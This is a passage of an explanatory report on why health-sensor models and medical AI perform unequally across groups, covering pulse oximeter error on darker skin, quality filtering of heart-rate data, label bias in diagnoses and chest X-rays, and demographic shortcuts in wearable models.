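Suppose that people's true heart rates have a standard deviation s of 15 beats per minute, and that a window gives a reading with random error of standard deviation n. If both are normally distributed, the best possible model still has a typical (root-mean-square) error of

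s·n / √(s² + n²).

That error is 4.7 beats per minute in a group with n = 5 and 8.3 in a group with n = 10. Doubling the weight of the second group's windows changes neither s nor n. Drawing the same windows more often can even make predictions worse, because every copy contains the same noise and a flexible model may memorise it.

New recordings from the noisier group can still help until the model reaches this limit, because the model learns from them what that group's noise looks like. Measuring for longer at the time of use can lower the limit. Averaging four readings with independent noise would halve n from 10 to 5, and the model would then perform as well on the second group as on the first. But a badly fitting strap tends to spoil several windows in a row, so the gain is usually smaller.

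### The two-wavelength ratio in a pulse oximeter

Pulse oximetry is the best-documented case of a sensor that works differently on different skin. Blood that has given up its oxygen absorbs far more red light than oxygenated blood does, while in the infrared the two differ much less. The oximeter measures the pulsing and constant parts at both wavelengths and computes

R = (pulsing red / constant red) / (pulsing infrared / constant infrared).

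R rises as oxygen falls. The device looks up the matching oxygen level on a calibration curve, which manufacturers obtain by lowering the oxygen that volunteers breathe and comparing R with samples of their arterial blood. A rough textbook version of the curve is

oxygen saturation (%) ≈ 110 − 25R.

An R of 0.80 gives a reading of 90%. If something lowers R to 0.74 without changing the blood, the reading rises to 91.5%.

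Dividing by the constant part cancels the effect of melanin in the table above, but not in an oximeter that uses LEDs. Pologe, You and colleagues (2025) explain why in *Laser-based pulse oximetry eliminates pigmentation effects on oxygen saturation measurements*. An LED emits a band of wavelengths that can be more than 80 nanometres wide, and melanin absorbs more of the shorter ones. The red light that reaches the blood therefore has a longer average wavelength than the manufacturer intended. Deoxygenated blood absorbs less light at those longer wavelengths, so R falls and the reading is too high. The error grows as oxygen drops because there is more deoxygenated blood.

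They tested this with nail polish that, like melanin, absorbs more light at shorter wavelengths. The polish shifted the central wavelength of a red LED's light by about 7 nanometres. With the polish in front of an artificial finger filled with human blood, an ordinary oximeter read too high at low oxygen levels. An oximeter with lasers, whose red light spans less than one nanometre of wavelength, gave the same readings with and without the polish.

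Putcha, Schichlein and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing the influence of skin pigmentation on pulse oximetry*, compared pigmented and unpigmented skin on two spotted pigs. They lowered the pigs' blood oxygen from 100% to about 70% while identical sensors recorded from dark and pale patches on each animal. Under dark skin, the pulsing part of the red signal changed less as oxygen fell, whereas the infrared signal was largely unaffected. Because each pair of patches belonged to one animal, differences in illness or blood chemistry cannot explain the result. However, the study used only two pigs, and its sensors measured reflected light, while a finger clip measures light that passes through the finger.

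Balanced data can spread the error from this mechanism across groups but cannot remove it. Suppose that, at the same true oxygen level, R is lower in darker skin by an amount equivalent to 1.5 percentage points of oxygen saturation. A curve fitted only to light-skinned volunteers gives readings 1.5 points too high for dark-skinned patients. A curve fitted to equal numbers of both groups gives readings about 0.75 points too high for dark-skinned patients and 0.75 too low for light-skinned patients. The average absolute errors may be equal, but two patients with the same blood oxygen still get readings 1.5 points apart, so a single alarm threshold will still miss more episodes of low oxygen in darker-skinned patients. To remove the difference, the device needs either information about the skin or a different light source.

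### Missed low oxygen in patients

Researchers at the University of Michigan brought the problem to wide attention in 2020. They compared oximeter readings and arterial blood samples taken within ten minutes of each other, from patients receiving oxygen at the university's hospital and intensive-care patients at 178 hospitals. They counted how often the true saturation was below 88% when the oximeter showed 92% to 96%, a range that would usually reassure a doctor.

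| Patients | Black | White |
|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 88 of 749 (11.7%) | 99 of 2,778 (3.6%) |
| 178 hospitals | 160 of 939 (17.0%) | 546 of 8,795 (6.2%) |

In the Michigan group, adjusting for age, sex and the state of the circulation barely changed the result. The AUROC for detecting a saturation below 88% was also lower for Black patients, at 0.84 against 0.89. A uniform shift in the readings would not lower the AUROC, so the readings may also have separated low from adequate oxygen less well in these patients. A different spread of true oxygen levels could have contributed to the gap. The study used recorded race, so it could not relate the errors to skin tone.

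In *The impact of skin tone on performance of pulse oximeters*, Martin, Doidge and colleagues (2026) tested five fingertip oximeters that England's health service had supplied for home use during the pandemic. Staff in 24 intensive-care units took 11,018 paired readings from 903 patients, and a handheld instrument measured skin colour on the back of the hand.

At the same true saturation, the five devices read 0.6 to 1.5 percentage points higher for a typical patient with dark skin than for one with light skin. This small difference led to a much larger one in how often the devices missed low saturation. When true saturation was 92% or less, they read above 94% in 7.6% to 62.2% of cases for patients with dark skin, compared with 1.2% to 26.9% for patients with light skin. False alarms were less common for patients with dark skin.

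All five devices read too low at high saturations and too high at low ones. The upward shift therefore made readings for dark-skinned patients more accurate when their oxygen was high and less accurate when it was low. Martin and colleagues reject the simple view that oximeters work worse on dark skin. Still, missing low oxygen is usually more dangerous than raising a false alarm.

The standard accuracy measure hardly registered any of this. Regulators use the root-mean-square error, A_rms, which combines the average error with random scatter:

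A_rms = √(average error² + scatter²).

Suppose the scatter is normally distributed and is 3 points. An average error of 1.5 points raises A_rms only from 3.0 to 3.4. But for a patient with a true saturation of 91%, the chance of a reading above 94% rises from 16% to 31%.

Martin and colleagues studied critically ill patients. Poor circulation in the fingers can worsen the effect of skin tone, so the size of the error may differ in people at home. They also cite earlier studies with conflicting results. Darker skin increased the error in a study of 394 intensive-care patients but made no difference in one of 400 hospital patients. Both studies relied on subjective assessments of skin tone.

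The error can also affect diagnoses that depend on drops in oxygen, such as that of sleep apnoea, in which breathing repeatedly stops or weakens during sleep. In a study by researchers at Mass General Brigham, a US hospital group, oxygen-based scoring identified roughly 20% fewer of the breathing events defined by airflow in Black participants than in white ones (*Pulse oximetry may miss sleep apnea in Black patients*, 2026).

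### A laser in place of the LED

If the error occurs because an LED emits a range of wavelengths, a laser should remove it in people as well as on a laboratory bench. Pologe and colleagues tested nine volunteers with very dark skin and nine with very light skin. Each volunteer wore two commercial LED oximeters and four laser prototypes while the researchers lowered their blood oxygen in steps. The table gives the average error in percentage points.

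| Device | Dark skin | Light skin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masimo Rad-97 (LED) | 3.07 | 2.27 | 0.80 |
| Medtronic PM1000N (LED) | 3.25 | 1.03 | 2.22 |
| Laser prototypes | 0.26 | −0.01 | 0.27 |

With the lasers, the difference between the groups nearly disappeared, and the readings were no more scattered for dark skin than for light. This is good evidence for the mechanism, especially alongside the nail-polish test, but weaker evidence about a finished product, because the study had only 18 volunteers, all healthy, and four of the five researchers worked for the company that owns the prototypes. One of the LED devices also read more than two points too high on light skin, so pigment was not its only problem. In *Cause, effect, and remediation of melanin-associated bias in pulse oximetry*, Benner, Goel and Rea (2026) modelled the risk of missed low oxygen from published error figures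 and also proposed single-wavelength light to reduce it.

### What regulators ask for

The international standard for pulse oximeters requires measurements from only ten people and, as Martin and colleagues point out, relies on A_rms alone. According to Pologe and colleagues, a 2025 draft revision would require at least 24 people, including six from the three darkest categories of the Monk scale and six from the three lightest.

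In 2013, the FDA recommended, but did not require, testing on people with a range of skin tones. Sleep Review reports that only 25% of the agency's clearance summaries since 2016 contain any term relating to race, ethnicity or skin colour, up from 4.1% before the recommendation. A summary may omit tests the manufacturer ran, so these figures don't show exactly how many devices went untested.

In January 2025 the FDA published a stricter draft. It recommends testing at least 150 participants and assessing their skin tone both by eye, on the Monk scale, and by instrument, as the individual typology angle. Manufacturers would have to report A_rms and also examine how the average error varies with skin tone. But the proposed limit on that variation is loose. At the saturations that Martin and colleagues studied, a device would pass with a variation of 1.5 points across 100 degrees of typology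 angle. Their typical dark-skinned and light-skinned patients were 90 degrees apart, and a difference of 0.6 to 1.5 points between them was accompanied by large differences in how often low oxygen was missed.

The guidance was still a draft in October 2026. In *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, Taylor (2026) reports that the FDA put it on a second-tier list for the 2027 fiscal year, meaning the agency will finish it if resources permit. Even the final version would not be binding. The draft also excludes oximeters sold for general wellness, which, according to Healthcare Dive, include many of those sold in pharmacies and online.

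Manufacturers continue to advertise the older measure. Philips received FDA clearance for a new finger sensor in July 2026, and Pennic (2026), in *Philips Earns FDA 510(k) Clearance for Next-Generation Reusable SpO₂ Clip Sensor*, reports an A_rms of 1.6% across diverse skin tones. That overall error is low, but readers cannot tell from it whether the sensor reads higher on dark skin than on light skin.

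### Heart rate at the wrist

The oximetry findings do not transfer directly to models that estimate heart rate. Blood oxygen estimates depend on the exact relative size of two signals, while heart rate estimates depend on the timing of the beats, which dimmer light doesn't change. Heart rate errors should appear only when noise is strong enough to hide a beat or be mistaken for one.

This may be one reason the evidence on heart rate is less consistent. Mulholland, MacDonald and colleagues (2025), in *Influence of skin pigmentation on the accuracy and data quality*, describe earlier results on skin tone as mixed and note that none of those studies had measured melanin in participants' skin. Their own study of 28 adults at rest, during exercise and in recovery used an instrument reading of skin colour that closely tracks melanin.

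Small samples are another likely reason. Sixteen of those adults were White and ten were Black. If people's average errors have a standard deviation of 5 beats per minute, the margin of error for the difference between the groups is about ±4 beats per minute. A study this small could easily miss a real difference of 2 or 3 beats per minute, or find one by chance.

The studies also test different devices. In *Validity of heart rate measurements in wrist-based monitors across skin tones*, Hung, Serwa and colleagues (2025) compared one Fitbit model with a chest strap at several levels of effort on an exercise bike. Icenhower, Murphy and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the accuracy of Garmin PPG sensors on differing skin types*, tested a different brand. They argue that such studies should be repeated regularly because manufacturers keep changing their devices. A result from an older watch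 may therefore not hold for the watch used to record a new training set.

Body mass has received less attention than skin tone. Kostrna, Oparina and colleagues (2026), in *PPG-Based Heart Rate Accuracy in Hispanic Adults with Fitzpatrick III–V Skin Tones*, describe accuracy across levels of body-mass index as uncertain. They tested Apple, Fitbit, Samsung and Garmin devices on 58 Hispanic adults during moderate and vigorous cycling. Studying one ethnic group makes it easier to separate the effect of body composition from that of ethnicity. But the sample included no one with the palest or darkest skin types, so it is poorly suited to finding an effect of skin tone.

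Tattoos provide a useful comparison because the same person can wear the sensor on tattooed and bare skin. In *The Effect of Tattoos on Heart Rate Validity*, Navalta, Perez and colleagues (2025) tested an armband on 25 people. On tattooed skin, the average error was 22.9% at rest, 7.5% while walking and 5.1% while running. At a resting heart rate of 70, an error of 22.9% is about 16 beats per minute.

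If movement were the main cause, running should have produced the largest error. Exercise may have increased blood flow in the skin and so strengthened the pulse under the ink. The experiment shows that a dense pigment can spoil a heart-rate reading. But tattoo ink is not melanin and lies deeper in the skin, so the size of the error is a poor guide to the error on dark skin.

### Readings that disappear

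Average error is calculated only from the readings that a device or researcher keeps. Most PPG studies first discard windows that look too noisy. For instance, Putcha and colleagues dropped a window if it failed any of several checks, such as whether the pulse was strong enough relative to the constant part of the signal and whether successive beats had similar shapes. If one group's windows fail more often, the poorer recordings show up as missing data instead of higher error.

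In this invented example, the model's error is 4 beats per minute on clean windows and 15 on noisy ones, whichever group they come from.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Windows that pass the quality check | 90% | 60% |
| Error on the windows that pass | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Error on all windows | 5.1 | 8.4 |

A study that tests only on clean windows would find no gap. In use, group B would either receive less accurate estimates or see no reading 40% of the time. Missing readings matter most for conditions that come and go, such as some irregular heart rhythms, because the watch has fewer chances to catch an episode.

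The same filter affects training. If both groups started with 1,000 windows, it would leave 900 for group A and 600 for group B. Inverse-frequency weights would give the groups equal influence again by counting group B's cleanest windows more heavily. The model would still not be trained on the noisy windows that make up much of group B's data in daily life.

The laser study may contain a real case of a sensor recording some bodies less well. Pologe and colleagues excluded laser readings with a weak pulse, meaning that the pulsing part of the signal was 1% or less of the constant part. Each LED device supplied 93 readings from dark-skinned volunteers and 95 from light-skinned ones, so the four lasers should have supplied about 372 and 380. The analysis includes 317 and 363, so about 15% of the readings from dark-skinned volunteers and 4% of those from light-skinned volunteers appear to be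 missing. With nine people per group, one or two volunteers with cold hands could account for the difference. Melanin should not change the ratio of the pulsing part to the constant part much, since it dims both. But the filter probably made the dark-skinned group's results look better.

Stricter filtering does not necessarily remove a difference in quality either. In the pig experiment, estimates from different places on the body agreed less well under pigmented than unpigmented skin, both before and after Putcha and colleagues removed the windows that failed their checks. A study should therefore report the share of windows kept from each group and the error with and without the filter.

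### ECG signals

ECG uses no light, so skin colour does not affect it optically. An ECG electrode picks up small voltages on the skin, and the signal depends on how well the electrode makes contact and where it sits relative to the heart. Dry skin, body hair and sweat can disturb the contact.

Body shape may matter too. A standard 12-lead recording uses six electrodes at set points across the chest. Breast tissue can make those points harder to find, so staff may place the electrodes too high or too low. A model could then misread a difference in placement as a difference in the heart. Fat and breast tissue also put more distance between the heart and the electrodes, which can lower the voltage. Watches avoid the chest by recording between the wrist and a finger of the other hand, but they give only one view of the heart and need good skin contact with dry metal.

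How much these differences contribute to performance gaps is unclear. Hsieh and colleagues' model for detecting a weak heartbeat ranked patients almost equally well in both sexes, so any difference in signal quality had little effect on its ranking. Sensor placement could matter more for a task that depends on the exact height of a wave.

### Gaps between women and men

Most of the evidence that signal models still have performance gaps after balanced training concerns sex, but the evidence on sensors is mostly about skin tone. Differences in light absorption by melanin do not obviously explain why a model would be less accurate for women. The sensor explanation would need another cause, such as smaller wrists, looser straps or colder hands, and the rebalancing experiments measured none of these.

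A fixed difference in signal quality should also put the same sex at a disadvantage whichever model researchers use, but on BUT-PPG, the smartphone dataset, the disadvantaged sex changed with the model. In Panchumarthi and colleagues' experiments, the error was larger for men after training on DaLiA and for women after training on MIMIC. The DaLiA difference could be chance, since its confidence interval includes zero. But the disadvantaged sex on BUT-PPG also varied among Kataria and colleagues' frozen models, even with the same labelled data, so poorer recordings of one sex cannot be the whole explanation there.

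The explanation is more plausible for Kataria and colleagues' results on DaLiA, where errors were consistently larger for women. Participants wore the sensor on the wrist while moving about, and poor fit would degrade the signal most in those conditions.

Researchers could test this by comparing women's and men's windows with similar noise, heart rate and activity. To measure noise, they could use DaLiA's chest ECG, which was recorded at the same time as the wrist signal, to check how clearly each known heartbeat appears in the PPG. Matching on noise alone would not be enough, because vigorous movement makes the signal noisier and also raises the heart rate, which can make the prediction harder for a separate reason. Poorer signals would be the likely cause if the gap disappeared, but the cause would have to be something else if the gap stayed the same.

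Researchers could also add noise to the men's windows until the pulse was as hard to see as in the women's, then rerun the model. If men's error rose to the level of women's, the difference in noise would be large enough to produce the gap. The most direct test is to record the same people with a better sensor, as Pologe and colleagues did for blood oxygen, and measure the gap again. No one has run this test on a foundation model that estimates heart rate.

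## The view that health labels are less accurate for some groups

A model can learn the wrong patterns from clear recordings if the diagnoses attached to them, called labels, are wrong. Label bias means that labels are wrong more often, or in a different direction, for one group than for another. Balancing the training data changes how much each group's labels influence the model but does not correct them.

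### How a label goes wrong

A diagnosis usually enters a health record only after a person sees a doctor, the doctor suspects the illness and a test confirms it. Someone who misses any of these steps appears in the data as healthy. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) points out that a negative label may mean only that nobody tested the patient. Diagnosis also depends on doctors' judgement, which social context and scarce resources can influence, according to *Achieving Equity in Generative Artificial Intelligence in Cardiovascular Medicine* (2026).

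Labels also lag behind the onset of illness. If one group typically waits two years longer for a diagnosis than another, more of its ill members are labeled healthy at any given time.

### What a model learns from missed diagnoses

Suppose groups A and B have 1,000 people each, and 100 in each group have the same illness. Doctors have diagnosed 90 of the 100 in group A and 60 of the 100 in group B. The illness rate in the labels is therefore 9% for A and 6% for B, although the true rate is 10% in both groups.

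A model trained on these labels estimates the probability of a diagnosis, not of the illness. If doctors miss cases at random, then

P(diagnosed | signal) = 0.9 × P(ill | signal) in group A, and 0.6 × P(ill | signal) in group B.

A person whose signal implies a 70% chance of illness should therefore score 0.63 if they are in group A and 0.42 if they are in group B. At a threshold of 0.5, the model flags them only if they are in group A, and giving group B more weight does not change this.

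The model can treat the groups differently only if the signal reveals who belongs to which. Jones and Glocker (2025), in *A Primer on Causal and Statistical Dataset Biases*, express this as

P(label | signal) = Σ P(label | signal, group) × P(group | signal),

where the sum runs over the groups. If the signal contains no information about group, balanced data give everyone the average factor of 0.75. Both people then score 0.525, and the model flags both.

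Jones and Glocker tested how mislabelling one group affects models trained on medical images. For 11 combinations of dataset and demographic trait, they changed a random 25% of one group's positive labels to negative. They then compared models trained on the altered and original labels, testing both against correct labels. A separate classifier identified the groups with an AUROC ranging from 0.64 for sex in retinal photographs to 0.99 for sex in chest X-rays. Where this AUROC was below 0.9, the wrong labels caused no significant loss of accuracy. Above 0.9, the mislabelled group generally lost more accuracy the easier it was to identify, while the other group was mostly unaffected. Wearable models may be vulnerable to the same problem, since Narayanswamy and colleagues found clear patterns of age, sex and body-mass index in SensorFM's internal representations.

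Balancing diagnoses as well as groups would help more in the invented example. If the developer gave diagnosed and undiagnosed people equal total weight within each group, someone whose signal leaves no doubt about the illness would score about 0.99 in group A and 0.96 in group B, instead of 0.90 and 0.60. But this works only because the illness is equally common in both groups and doctors miss cases at random. If the illness were rarer in group B, the same weights would hide that difference.

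### How the same errors distort the test

Test labels usually come from the same source as training labels. Measured sensitivity is then the share of diagnosed people a model detects, while true sensitivity is the share of all ill people it detects. The table compares the two for three invented models.

| Model | Measured, A | Measured, B | True, A | True, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags 80% of ill people, diagnosed or not | 80% | 80% | 80% | 80% |
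| Flags exactly the people doctors diagnosed | 100% | 100% | 90% | 60% |
| Flags severe cases more often than mild ones | 77% | 90% | 74% | 66% |

The model that copies the doctors' diagnoses appears perfectly accurate in both groups, although it misses 10 ill people in group A and 40 in group B.

The last row shows a reversal, in which the model appears to work better for group B although it detects fewer of that group's cases. The row assumes that each group has 60 severe and 40 mild cases, and that doctors diagnose every severe case but only 30 of the mild cases in group A and none in group B. The model flags 54 severe cases in each group, along with 20 of the mild cases in group A and 12 in group B. Its results look better for group B because the test leaves out that group's mild cases, which are the hardest to detect.

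If the model with equal sensitivity also flags 5% of healthy people in each group, its measured false-positive rate is still higher in group B (8.2%) than in group A (5.8%). The difference comes entirely from ill people whom the model detected but doctors missed, because they are counted as false positives.

### Health costs as a stand-in for health needs

An accurately recorded label can still be biased if it measures the wrong thing. In the best-known example, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) used insurance and health records to study a commercial algorithm that US health systems use to select patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. By industry estimates, health systems apply such tools to about 200 million people a year. The algorithm did not use race, and it predicted each patient's health costs as a stand-in for health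 needs.

The cost predictions were about equally well calibrated for the 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients. In the top 5% of scores, actual costs averaged $35,541 for Black patients and $34,059 for White patients. But at the score where patients were automatically identified for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Care for Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than care for White patients with the same number of conditions, although everyone had insurance.

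Rebalancing the training data could not have helped much here, because the algorithm already predicted costs well for both groups. Obermeyer and colleagues instead trained three models in the same way, each on a different target, and compared the patients each model placed in the top 3% for risk.

| Target | Black patients in the top 3% | Share of all costs captured | Share of all active chronic conditions captured |
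|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A new target that combined health and cost cut this excess by 84%, to 7,758.

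The study is better known for estimating that removing the bias would raise the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. That estimate comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above the cut-off with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the margin. It measures the size of the disparity, while the 26.7% in the table better reflects what changing the target achieved.

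A count of chronic conditions still depends on diagnosis, so the new target has some of the same weakness. But the original finding also rests on measurements of blood pressure and blood sugar, which were worse for Black patients at the same score.

### The dispute over underdiagnosis in chest X-rays

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on three public X-ray collections, separately and combined. The collections contained 707,626 images in total. One label was "no finding", and they defined the underdiagnosis rate as the share of images with a recorded finding that the model classified as "no finding".

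In MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20 and people on Medicaid, and often higher still for patients in more than one of these groups. In one of the other collections, men and people over 80 had the highest rates. Groups with more underdiagnosis generally had fewer false alarms, which Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues took as evidence of selective underdiagnosis rather than random error.

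Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022) offered another explanation in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*. In Stanford's CheXpert dataset, "no finding" applies to 7% to 9% of women over 40 and 14% to 21% of women under 40, depending on race. A model that learns this difference will give younger women higher "no finding" scores. If the same threshold is used for everyone, the model will miss more illnesses and raise fewer false alarms among younger women, even if every label is correct.

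Bernhardt and colleagues objected mainly to the test labels. Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues had split each collection at random, so any underdiagnosis by doctors affected the training and test sets alike. A model that had copied the doctors' errors might therefore show no gap, while one that had avoided them might appear unfair. Interpreting the measured gap as underdiagnosis requires assuming that the test labels are correct. But then the training labels would be correct too, and the model could not have learned the bias from them. Bernhardt and colleagues concluded that this test could not establish whether the models were fair.

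Mukherjee, Shen and Liu (2022) published a second critique, *Confounding factors need to be accounted for in assessing bias*. According to The Pathologist, Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues accepted several points in reply, including the difficulty of training on biased data, but maintained that developers must address biases in the datasets before using such models in clinics. In their original paper, they had warned that the labels might contain the bias they were trying to measure.

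Newer models show similar gaps. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) reports underdiagnosis rates in MIMIC-CXR that differ by about 20 percentage points between women over 80 and women aged 18 to 40. Finding a gap again in the same collection does not settle whether its labels are less accurate for some groups.

Those labels contain errors because software extracted them from radiologists' reports. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, give an example in which a radiologist wrote that there was nothing to suggest pneumonia and the software recorded pneumonia. They also asked two radiologists to review labels from MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, and the radiologists often disagreed with the labels. To establish label bias, a review would also have to show that the error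 rate differs between groups.

### Experiments with two sets of labels

The effect of biased labels is easiest to see when a dataset also has better labels for comparison. In *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025) used breast scans in which both radiologists and software had outlined the tumours. They trained models to draw the outlines, using 349 patients from each of three age groups. The scores below measure the overlap between the model's outline and the test outline, from 0 to 1.

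| Training outlines | Test outlines | Aged 40 or under | Aged 55 or over | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' | Radiologists' | 0.730 | 0.770 | 0.040 |
| Radiologists' | Software's | 0.694 | 0.750 | 0.056 |
| Software's | Radiologists' | 0.680 | 0.746 | 0.066 |

Testing the same model against the software's outlines made the gap look 40% larger, and training on those outlines made the true gap 66% larger. Label bias therefore affected both the model and the measurement of its gap, even though the age groups were equal in size.

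But a gap of 0.040 remained when radiologists had drawn all the outlines. Either younger patients' tumours are harder to outline for another reason, or the radiologists were also less accurate for them. Dense breast tissue, which is more common in younger women, can obscure a tumour's edges for people as well as software.

According to *Towards Fairness under Label Bias in Image Segmentation* (2026), the most common form of label bias in medical outlines is drawing structures consistently too small or too large. A model cannot average out these errors as it can random ones.

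A small set of accurate labels may recover much of the performance lost to label errors. In *Exploring the interplay of label bias with subgroup size and separability* (2025), researchers trained models to classify breast density from mammograms and added label errors to one group of images, defined by the machine's manufacturer. When the errors affected the larger group, sensitivity for that group was 0.898 with correct validation labels and 0.518 with biased ones. Developers often use validation data to set a model's threshold. Correct validation labels probably helped because the model still ranked the images well and needed only a different threshold.

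### What wearable studies use as labels

Pretraining on signals alone uses no diagnoses, so label bias usually enters a wearable model when developers adapt or test it, but it can enter earlier if they also pretrain on health records. In *Learning Longitudinal Health Representations from EHR and Wearable Data*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained a model to link wearable signals to later events in patients' records. They note that these events depend on clinical decisions as well as health, and they describe labels from records as coarse and delayed.

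Of SensorFM's 35 test tasks, 21 use labels from participants' own reports, eight from screening questionnaires and six from laboratory tests. Some self-reported labels are simple facts such as height, but others are diagnoses of high blood pressure, diabetes or depression. To report a diagnosis correctly, a participant must have received one, remember it and be willing to disclose it.

A medication label also requires that a doctor has prescribed a drug and that the patient is taking it. A person with untreated diabetes is a negative example in SensorFM's diabetes-medication task. If untreated diabetes is more common in one group, a model can predict the label more accurately by giving that group lower scores.

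Questionnaires avoid some of these problems because every participant answers the same questions, whether or not they have seen a doctor. But people may describe the same symptoms differently. SensorFM's depression task counts a score of 10 or more as positive. If members of one group tend to score a point lower at the same severity, people who should score 10 will be recorded as negative. Narayanswamy and colleagues also warn that converting scores into yes-or-no labels can add noise near the threshold.

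Risk scores have a different weakness as labels. Three of SensorFM's tasks are to predict Framingham and ASCVD scores, which estimate a person's future risk of cardiovascular disease using formulas that include demographic features. Narayanswamy and colleagues say this probably explains why models given only demographic features predicted the scores well. For these and some other tasks, SensorFM may beat such models only at the largest training scales.

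A model that predicts a risk score well therefore does so partly by recovering age and sex. Suppose these two traits explain 60% of the variation in a score. A model that recovered them perfectly but learned nothing else about the heart would have a correlation of √0.6, or about 0.77, with the score. It could not rank two women of the same age by risk. Testing the model among people of the same sex and similar age would reveal this, as would using later heart attacks and strokes as the target.

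### Where label bias is a weak explanation

The heart-rate experiments in which a gap remained after rebalancing had far better labels. Researchers usually check heart rate against an ECG or a bedside monitor, which does not depend on access to a doctor or on anyone's memory. Label error could explain a gap of 3 or 4 beats per minute on DaLiA only if the reference readings were wrong by several beats for women and much more accurate for men. A faulty electrode could cause such an error for one participant, but it is unlikely to cause a gap that recurs across datasets. Blood oxygen is an intermediate case because when a study uses an ordinary oximeter as its reference, its labels include the oximeter's errors on dark skin.

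Hsieh and colleagues' ECG model also had relatively good labels. Every patient had a heart scan, so no one was labeled healthy just because they hadn't been tested.

For disease prediction, the explanation is stronger, but how strong depends on the performance measure. If doctors miss cases at random, the model still ranks patients within each group the same way, and the measured AUROC changes little. In the invented example, a true AUROC of 0.90 in both groups would measure as about 0.896 in group A and 0.883 in group B. Random misses can therefore cause large gaps in sensitivity at a shared threshold, but not a large AUROC gap. A large AUROC gap would require an additional cause, such as doctors missing a different kind of case in each group.

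*Algorithmic Bias in AI-Based Diagnostic Models* (2026), a systematic review, classified 19% of the instances of bias in the studies it reviewed as label or annotation bias and 38% as data representation problems. These figures measure how often researchers reported each problem and don't measure how much of any gap it caused.

### How to check the labels

The most direct way to check whether labels are less accurate for some groups is to re-examine a random sample from each group, including people labeled healthy, since missed cases are among them. Everyone should have the same test, close to the time of the recording, and the examiners should not know the original label or the model's prediction. In Rafferty and Rajan's study, radiologists judged whether they agreed with the existing labels, and seeing those labels may have influenced them.

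In the invented example, 1.1% of the people recorded as healthy in group A are actually ill, compared with 4.3% in group B. Re-examining 100 people recorded as healthy from each group would be too few to detect this 3.2-point difference, because the margin of error would be about ±4.5 percentage points. With 500 from each group, the margin would be about ±2 points, which is narrow enough to detect it. For an illness that affects 1% of people instead of 10%, more than 2,000 people from each group would be needed.

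Researchers could then score the same model against the old and new labels, as Parikh and colleagues did. If the gap changed, the old labels had distorted the measurement. Retraining the model on the corrected labels would show how much of the true gap it had learned from the old ones. Bernhardt and colleagues consider relabelling the most effective remedy for systematic underdiagnosis, and possibly the only one.

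Relabelling is harder for wearables than for X-rays, because a radiologist can look at an old image again but nobody can confirm diabetes from an old pulse recording. SensorFM's metabolic study allows a partial check, because its participants reported their diagnoses and had a blood test for long-term blood sugar. Among those whose results were in the diabetic range, researchers could compare how many in each group reported a diagnosis. The numbers would be small, since only about 86 of the 778 people in the pre-diabetes task had even moderately raised blood sugar.

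## The view that models use demographic traits as shortcuts

Even when the labels are correct, a model can learn to predict them without detecting the disease. If men in the training data have a condition more often than women, a model can reduce its loss by inferring sex from the signal. Researchers call sex a shortcut in this case because it predicts the label in the training data without reflecting the condition itself.

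### How a trait can replace signs of disease

In this invented training set, both groups have 1,000 people, but the disease is three times as common in group A.

| | Disease | No disease | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 300 | 700 | 1,000 |
| Group B | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The groups are already the same size, so inverse-frequency weights would all equal 1 and change nothing. If the developer had started with 4,000 people from group A and the same disease rates, weighting would have equalized the groups' influence but left the rates at 30% and 10%, because it gives a group's ill and healthy members the same weight.

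A model that recognized only each person's group would have an AUROC of 0.66 across all 2,000 people, but 0.50, which is chance, within each group.

In practice, a model would probably combine the group with real signs of disease. The best estimate of a person's risk then follows from

odds of disease = odds in the person's group × strength of the signs.

Suppose a pattern in the signal is four times as common in ill people as in healthy ones, and a person with this pattern has a 63% risk of illness in group A and a 31% risk in group B. If the model flags everyone above 50%, it flags people with the pattern in group A but not in group B.

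The next table shows the effect on a whole group. It assumes that the model measures one normally distributed sign of disease and that, in both groups, the sign's average is two standard deviations higher in ill people than in healthy people.

| Model | Group | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | AUROC within group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the sign and the group | A | 72% | 8% | 0.92 |
| Uses the sign and the group | B | 46% | 2% | 0.92 |
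| Uses the sign only | A and B | 62% | 5% | 0.92 |

The 26-point gap in sensitivity arises even though the groups are equal in size, their labels are correct and their signals are equally clear. A study that compared only the AUROC within each group would miss the gap.

To break the link between group and disease, the developer would have to weight each combination of group and disease status separately. Both groups would have a weighted disease rate of 20% if the weights were 0.67 for ill people and 1.14 for healthy people in group A, and 2.00 for ill people and 0.89 for healthy people in group B. The 100 ill people in group B would then account for half the total weight given to ill people.

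### Age and sex in wearable signals

A model can only take this shortcut if the signal reveals the trait. Wearable signals reveal age and sex very clearly.

Sensori is a foundation model pretrained on 24-hour recordings of wrist movement from 91,037 people in two health studies, UK Biobank and the China Kadoorie Biobank. In *Learning Human Health and Diseases from 24-hour Wrist Movement*, Wang, McGagh and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe on the frozen model to predict sex. The probe had an AUROC of 0.996 in UK Biobank participants from regions held out of training. A probe that used only the mean and standard deviation of acceleration had an AUROC of 0.630, so the model must encode much more than how vigorously people move.

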